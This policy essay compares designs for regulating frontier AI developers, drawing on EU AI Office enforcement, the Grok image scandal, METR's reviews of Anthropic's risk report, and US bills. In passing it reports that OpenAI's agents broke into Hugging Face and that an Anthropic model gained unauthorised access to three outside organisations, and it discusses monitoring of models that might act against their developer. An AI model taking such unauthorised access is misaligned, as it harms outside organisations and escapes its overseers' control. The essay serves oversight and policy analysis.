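Before August 2026, the Commission needed companies' consent to examine their models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand information and access, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

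The amendments also let the Office enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff when it investigates an AI system. This power covers only premises in the EU, and most leading developers train and test their models elsewhere. If Larkspur kept its test results in California, the Office would have to ask for them. The Office could also test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, which would check Larkspur's assurances better than reading its reports.

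The Office also has a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These could be its best chance of learning about a defect a company has hidden, since it would otherwise need to know what to test for.

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 staff in June, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. That leaves little more than one safety specialist per company, even before anyone is assigned to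 a long investigation.

The Office then turned to that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

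In September, a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, however, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged it to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines, and complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

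Four months is too short to call this a failure, especially since Ireland's data protection authority took almost four years to circulate a draft decision about Instagram. The Office may also lack the legal power to punish these incidents. The AI Act exempts some research and testing, and lawyers quoted in the press say this exemption covers the companies' tests. If the lawyers are right, giving national authorities the same powers would not help, because they would be enforcing the same Act.

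### What other regulators can still do

The Office's exclusive power covers only the AI Act. Suppose Larkspur made both its chatbot and the model behind it, and has its European headquarters in Dublin:

| Law | Who can enforce it against Larkspur | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The AI Office alone | Ignoring a serious risk from a very powerful model |
| GDPR | Ireland's authority as lead; others can object | Using private conversations unlawfully |
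| Consumer law | National consumer authorities | Advertising a safety filter that doesn't work |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission or a national coordinator, if Larkspur runs a platform | Failing to deal with illegal content |

Italy has used two of these laws against chatbots. Its privacy authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, and its competition authority got DeepSeek to give clearer warnings. The AI Act would not prevent either kind of case today. Consumer law is probably the most useful backup for Larkspur's broken filter, because a misleading safety claim can be illegal even if the model is not powerful enough for the AI Act's strictest duties to apply.

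The amendments make it harder for these regulators to help one another. Regulators can use evidence from an AI Act case to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the other way round, only if the company agrees. This protects companies from having answers they gave for one purpose used for another. But the Commission enforces both laws against the largest platforms, so a company could stop the Commission from using evidence it already holds.

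Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain AI Act documents, but they must now request them from the authority supervising the system. They can still question companies directly if another law allows it.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to remove the person's clothes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, estimates that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of women and minors on 7 January.

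Regulators and X responded over the next six weeks:

| Date (2026) | Who | Law | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X | – | Limits Grok's image tool on X to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | X | – | Says Grok on X will stop editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes |
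| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Search X's offices |
| 3 February | The UK's data protection authority | UK data protection law | Opens investigations into X and Grok's developer, xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) | GDPR | Opens an inquiry into X |

X made both changes before the Commission or the Irish authority opened a formal investigation into the images. Ofcom's announcement may have helped prompt the second change, which came two days later. But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days earlier, and California announced its own investigation on 14 January. Because so many authorities were putting pressure on X at once, the changes cannot be attributed to any single action. They were also incomplete. Journalists who tested Grok in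 the following weeks could still get sexualised images of real people from it.

The clearest duplication within the EU is between the Commission and the DPC. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess risks to the public, and the GDPR requires it to assess risks to people whose data it uses, so both authorities have reason to ask what X checked before it released the tool. The DPC can also ask whether X had any legal basis for altering people's photographs, which only privacy law covers. The Commission and Ofcom are also examining similar questions in their cases, but neither can protect people in the other's territory.

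The French case overlaps less because prosecutors can seek evidence of crimes that platform and privacy regulators don't investigate. According to a report that Vergnolle cites, they suspected Elon Musk, X's owner, of encouraging the controversy to inflate the company's value.

In Britain, a second regulator covered part of a legal gap. Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The data protection authority could investigate xAI as well as X, because data protection law applies based on the use of personal data rather than the type of service.

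The AI Act played no part in stopping the images. In January the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for AI models, and the Act did not specifically ban "nudification" tools. If the Act had replaced the other laws instead of adding to them, no European regulator could have acted against Grok that winter.

None of the regulators prevented the scandal. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without assessing Grok, although the chatbot was part of the platform. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Only the Commission enforces the duty to assess such risks, and it opened its formal investigation into Grok only after the images had spread.

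That investigation was still pending on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. An earlier case against X, over other violations of the same law, led to a €120 million fine after almost two years. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

### If it happened again

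The AI Act's new ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. It also covers a general chatbot if such images are a foreseeable result and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

Grok would fall under the AI Office's exclusive power on two grounds, because one corporate group makes both the model and the chatbot, and because the chatbot is built into a very large platform. The Commission would therefore control both the AI Act case and the Digital Services Act case. Vergnolle notes that the US government is pressing Europe to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. If that pressure made the Commission reluctant to confront X, it could weaken both cases.

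The amendments also make a platform's own risk report the first step in assessing the AI built into it. X's reports would have given the AI Office no warning about Grok. The Office can still investigate without waiting for a report, and Grok is a good reason to do so.

### From Dublin to Brussels

Critics of the GDPR complain that companies gather in one country and overload its regulator. The AI Act largely solves the clustering, because the same AI Office supervises a developer wherever it puts its European headquarters. But the overload remains, because the cases pile up at the AI Office in Brussels instead.

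The AI Act also lacks the GDPR's main protection against a lenient regulator. Other authorities could overrule the DPC, as they did in the Meta cases, but national authorities have no vote on the AI Office's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines, but it has no fine to review if the Office never opens a case.

The missing vote matters less if a company has hidden the violation, because the other authorities are unlikely to find it either, as in the TikTok case. For Larkspur's hidden defect, one team able to test the model would be more useful than 27 authorities voting on its paperwork. Few people have the skills to test advanced models, so it also makes sense to employ them in one place.

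But shared testing doesn't require exclusive enforcement. The Office could keep its specialists and its role as lead authority, while a national authority gained the power to act in its own country if the Office missed the four-month deadline or gave inadequate reasons for refusing. The national authority would need the Office's test results to do this properly. Some national cases would probably be mistaken, and companies might face different orders in different countries, so any order to withdraw a model should go quickly to an EU court.

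## Whether the answer differs for frontier developers

The few companies that train the most capable AI models hold almost all the evidence about those models, and a serious failure could do harm that no court can repair. Supporters of a single expert regulator and supporters of several regulators both cite these facts. Whether the facts favor one regulator or several depends largely on how often a second regulator would miss the same violations as the first.

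If each regulator misses 40% of violations and their misses are independent, the second one catches 24 more violations in every 100. If the correlation between their misses is 0.8, the same formula gives about 5:

**0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.048**

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI regulators, but 0.8 is plausible if they all depend on the companies for evidence. The correlation would be that high if companies hid about 35% of violations from every regulator and each regulator independently missed 8% of the rest. A third regulator of the same kind would then catch only about 0.4 more violations out of every 100.

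### What five more catches are worth

Suppose one missed violation in 100 leads to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The average miss then costs $10 billion, and a second regulator saves about $480 million per violation if it acts in time. A regulator that costs $100 million a year to run would pay for itself even if the industry committed only one such violation about every five years. If the average miss cost $1 million instead, the same regulator would save $48,000 per violation and would be a waste of money.

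False alarms can change the answer. Suppose that developers make 40 lawful releases a year, that each regulator wrongly stops 5% of them, and that each wrongful stop costs $500 million in delay. If the regulators' false alarms also have a correlation of 0.8, the second regulator adds about $190 million a year in wrongful stops, and is worth having if the industry commits at least three dangerous violations every five years. If the false alarms are independent, the second regulator adds $950 million a year, and is worth having only if the industry commits more than two dangerous violations a year.

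Regulators' misses and false alarms need not be equally correlated. Regulators may all miss the same violations because a company has hidden the evidence, yet raise different false alarms because they have different politics or read the law differently. The worst second regulator would therefore have no new evidence and a strong urge to intervene.

The benefit is also fragile. If sharing the job made each regulator less diligent, so that it missed 45% of violations instead of 40%, the two together would catch no more than a single regulator that missed 40%. The saving also depends on how often a miss leads to disaster. If only one miss in 1,000 did, the saving would fall to $48 million per violation, so the case for a second regulator is strong only when catastrophe is a realistic result of a miss.

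### Few companies and few experts

Having few companies to oversee makes a second regulator cheaper. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, while American bank supervisors oversee thousands of banks. One organisation can already assess much of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

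There are so few frontier developers, though, that a backup regulator could go years without a case and lose its skills, as Britain's industry regulators did with competition law. Regular testing would keep its staff in practice.

The shortage of experts is a better argument for one regulator. The EU's AI Office has 36 people in its evaluation unit, and splitting such a team in two could leave neither half able to test a new model properly. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar problem with a blueprint for American regulation. The blueprint relies on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess models. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so a staff shortage would lead to automatic approval.

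Despite the shortage, two authorities could both have enforcement power. One expert team could test the models and send its results to both, and either could act on them. Camacho and Glicksman suggested this division for pollution research. It protects against an authority that ignores a bad result, but not against a test that misses the defect, so the second authority needs at least a few specialists who can repeat some tests and try others.

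Experts disagree about whether the testers should work for the government. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry while there are so few developers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, says he prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers because fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Competition could bring in new expertise, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose and pay the verifiers. Washington Mutual's regulator had a similar incentive to be lenient because it depended on the bank's fees.

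### What METR learned from the private report

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company argued that there was little danger of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew on the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that the public version left out led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

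Every regulator that had only the public version would have started with the same overly favourable picture of the monitoring, so five such regulators might have been less useful than one with the internal report.

Jurkovic and colleagues still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. They also relied entirely on Anthropic's account, so they could not have caught a problem that the company had left out of both versions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

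A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much better access because Anthropic shared the private report and a large amount of other unpublished data. The main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

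METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two careful reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same figures, so a second regulator can still be useful when it relies on the same evidence as the first.

These reviews are encouraging evidence about access, but Anthropic chose to allow them, and a company with more to hide could refuse. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is no real check because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that it has these ties and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges probably goes too far, since METR did publish criticism of Anthropic, but is right about authority. A regulator needs a legal right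 to the evidence that does not depend on the company's goodwill.

Official policy has so far left frontier developers much of the choice over who assesses their safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If federal and state regulators both rely on the auditor a company hired, they have only one source of information between them.

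Because companies control the evidence, there is reason to prefer one regulator with full access over several without it. This supports adding a second regulator only if it can collect its own evidence.

### Access for a second regulator

A second regulator would need more than a copy of what the company gave the first. At a minimum, it should be able to:

- choose its own tests and run them on unreleased models, including those that only the company's staff use;
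- take its own samples from the records of what AI agents did and what the monitoring system flagged;
- question employees without their managers present and hear from whistleblowers directly;
- receive incident reports at the same time as the first regulator;
- act on its findings without the company's consent, subject to a court's protection of real secrets.

Sampling matters because a company can mislead a regulator without saying anything false. Larkspur, the chatbot company from the earlier examples, could hand over thousands of short conversations in which its safety filter worked. A regulator that drew its own sample would have a good chance of including the long ones in which the filter failed.

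Whistleblowers matter because they can reveal problems that nobody has thought to test for, but they also take risks. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. A reporting channel that runs only through the first regulator would be a poor safeguard if that regulator had become too close to the company.

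If this kind of access reduced the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, the second regulator would catch 12 extra violations in 100 instead of about 5, a gain of about 7. Adding a third regulator with the same poor access would catch only 0.4 more.

### Keeping secrets

A regulator may need to see how a developer protects its model, or how someone could use the model to build a weapon. This material could leak from any office that holds it, so each added office raises the risk. If each office had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, two offices would have about a 4% chance of at least one leak, and fifty would have a 64% chance. Scott Sagan's warning about guards at nuclear sites also applies to regulators, because adding one can cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

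Regulators can reduce the danger of leaks by reading sensitive files at the company instead of taking copies. Even so, the need for secrecy is a strong argument against giving all fifty states full access.

The need for secrecy is a weaker argument against a single backup regulator than against several. Secrecy also hides the main regulator's own failures from journalists, courts and other enforcers. A newspaper learned about Wells Fargo's fake accounts, but one is unlikely to learn the details of a classified test. Secrecy is therefore a reason to have one main regulator and one backup with the same security clearance.

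### Speed and harm that cannot be undone

METR's second review of Anthropic's report came out 16 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed. That is quick for a careful outside review, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days. A backup regulator that had to wait 60 days before acting, as the US deposit insurer normally does, would have been too late to intervene during the attack.

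The need for speed is a reason to have two regulators that can each order a short halt without waiting for the other. A false alarm also costs much less if the halt lasts only three days. If a month's delay costs a developer $500 million, three days cost about $50 million. A regulator that found something serious could ask a court for more time.

Punishment after the event deters a company only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay. It also can't recover a dangerous model that thieves have copied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, and includes irreversible harm from the company's internal use of its models. A licence that covers only public release would come too late to prevent that harm.

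The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to have a second regulator that can intervene before a dangerous training run or internal use. But delay can also do permanent harm, because some patients may die while regulators hold back a model that would have found a treatment or a flaw in hospital software. A second regulator should therefore be able to stop a model briefly on suspicion, but should need stronger evidence to stop it for months.

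### Four designs compared

The table applies the same assumptions to four possible systems for approving or stopping models. Each regulator misses 40% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones, and both correlations are 0.8.

| Design | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exclusive federal licensor | 40% | 5% | Every model waits for one decision |
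| Federal rules that states may also enforce | 35% with one equally informed state; almost 40% if states lack access | 6% with one state, more with several | None for safe models unless someone intervenes |
| A backup that may act after a deadline | 35%, if the backup acts in time | 6% | The backup loses time while it waits |
| Two bodies that must both approve | 35% | 6% | Every model waits for the slower body |

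On paper the last three catch the same share of dangerous models. They differ mainly in who has to wait.

An exclusive licensor makes the best use of scarce experts and gives developers one clear answer, but nobody else can correct a wrong approval.

The Live Nation trial suggests that state enforcement of federal rules protects well against a federal regulator that knows about a violation but won't pursue it. It would protect much less against a hidden defect, because few states could test a frontier model. Several states could also raise false alarms over the same release.

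Requiring two approvals may suit the few models that could help someone build a biological weapon. For ordinary releases, it would probably cause too much delay and shirked responsibility, as it did in China's foreign investment reviews.

A backup regulator that can act if the first misses a deadline is the best compromise for most frontier models, but only with three changes to the usual version. First, the deadline should be days rather than months, and the backup should be able to order a short emergency halt immediately. Second, the backup should have full access to the evidence from the start, so that it doesn't have to begin its investigation when the deadline expires. Third, it should be able to challenge a bad decision as well as a missing one. Otherwise, the first regulator could shut it out by quickly approving a dangerous model.

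The backup enforcer should also answer to different political leaders than the primary one. The Commerce Department and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, both answer to the president, so a body chosen jointly by the states, with its own small technical staff, would be more independent than a second federal agency. A joint body would also avoid the need to share secrets with fifty separate state offices.

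### The argument over state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers to follow published safety plans, undergo outside audits and report incidents to both federal and state regulators, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft would also preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models.

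The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that under the draft, state attorneys general could seek penalties, but a federal case would freeze and override theirs. This is concurrent enforcement with federal priority, much like the European Commission's power to take competition cases from national authorities. It would prevent conflicting orders, but a federal agency could also block a strong state case by filing a weak one. Letting the state's case resume if the federal one stalled or settled cheaply would solve much of this problem.

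The preemption clause caused most of the opposition. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the clause made it harmful overall. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled (quoted in Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That September, ARI (2026) published an advocacy coalition's letter asking the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

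Carson's argument is about rules as much as enforcers, and recent events support it. An exclusive federal regulator offers no protection until Congress creates one. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

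Critics of state regulation want a single set of national rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must override state ones because patchworks of rules have proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wrote a draft federal statute in 2025, proposed a narrower federal role. Congress would set the rules for training, testing and releasing models, while states would keep their authority over how people use AI and their general consumer, contract and criminal laws.

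Ball's division would avoid fifty different rules for training a single model and leave room for many of the current suits over ChatGPT. It would help less with a dangerous model that a company used only internally, because such a model has no customers for consumer law to protect. For states to provide a backup in that case, they would need a role in enforcing the federal rules.

States have defended their laws since the first attempts at preemption, and outside groups have helped them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws.

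Developers have tended to offer voluntary oversight. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared these evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges, who quotes the proposal, objects that bank supervisors have legal authority. Lau and colleagues report that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump later that month. OpenAI's change of mind about California's frontier law is welcome, but it shows why a regulator's access should not depend on what a company supports at the time.

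### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, the main federal bills had moved towards the states' position. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version no longer preempted stronger state laws, and Obernolte had not formally joined it.

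Hashim and colleagues compare that version with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

| Bill | Federal control over models | Who tests them | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
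| FRONTIER | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations | One federal regulator, with separate state laws |
| MONITOR | Approval required before release | Independent verification organisations | One federal licensor, with separate state laws |
| SAFE AI | Binding safety standards and power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | One federal regulator, with separate state laws |

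Preserving state laws does not let states enforce the federal ones. If the Commerce Department wrongly approved a model under MONITOR, California could still enforce its own law on safety plans, but that would not revoke the federal approval. Most states have no frontier law. The three bills therefore protect states' right to write their own rules more clearly than they provide a backup if the federal decision is wrong.

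MONITOR gives the strongest protection against a slow regulator because developers have to wait for approval, but a slow regulator also delays safe models. Its outside verifiers could add a real check if the government assigned them, but if companies chose them, the Commerce Department might approve models based on evidence from verifiers friendly to those companies.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to solve the evidence problem. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they could find dangers that a release licence would catch too late. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of its AI research. One of the sponsors, Sara Jacobs, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*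 (2026).

A state backup could use the same evaluators' raw results and add a few tests of its own. This would cost little and keep the secrets in two places instead of fifty. It would also give evaluators inside a company a second official who could act on their warning if the Commerce Secretary ignored a dangerous result.

The draft's timetable is a more immediate problem. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the draft became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If those include the evaluators, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model during that time but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify one.
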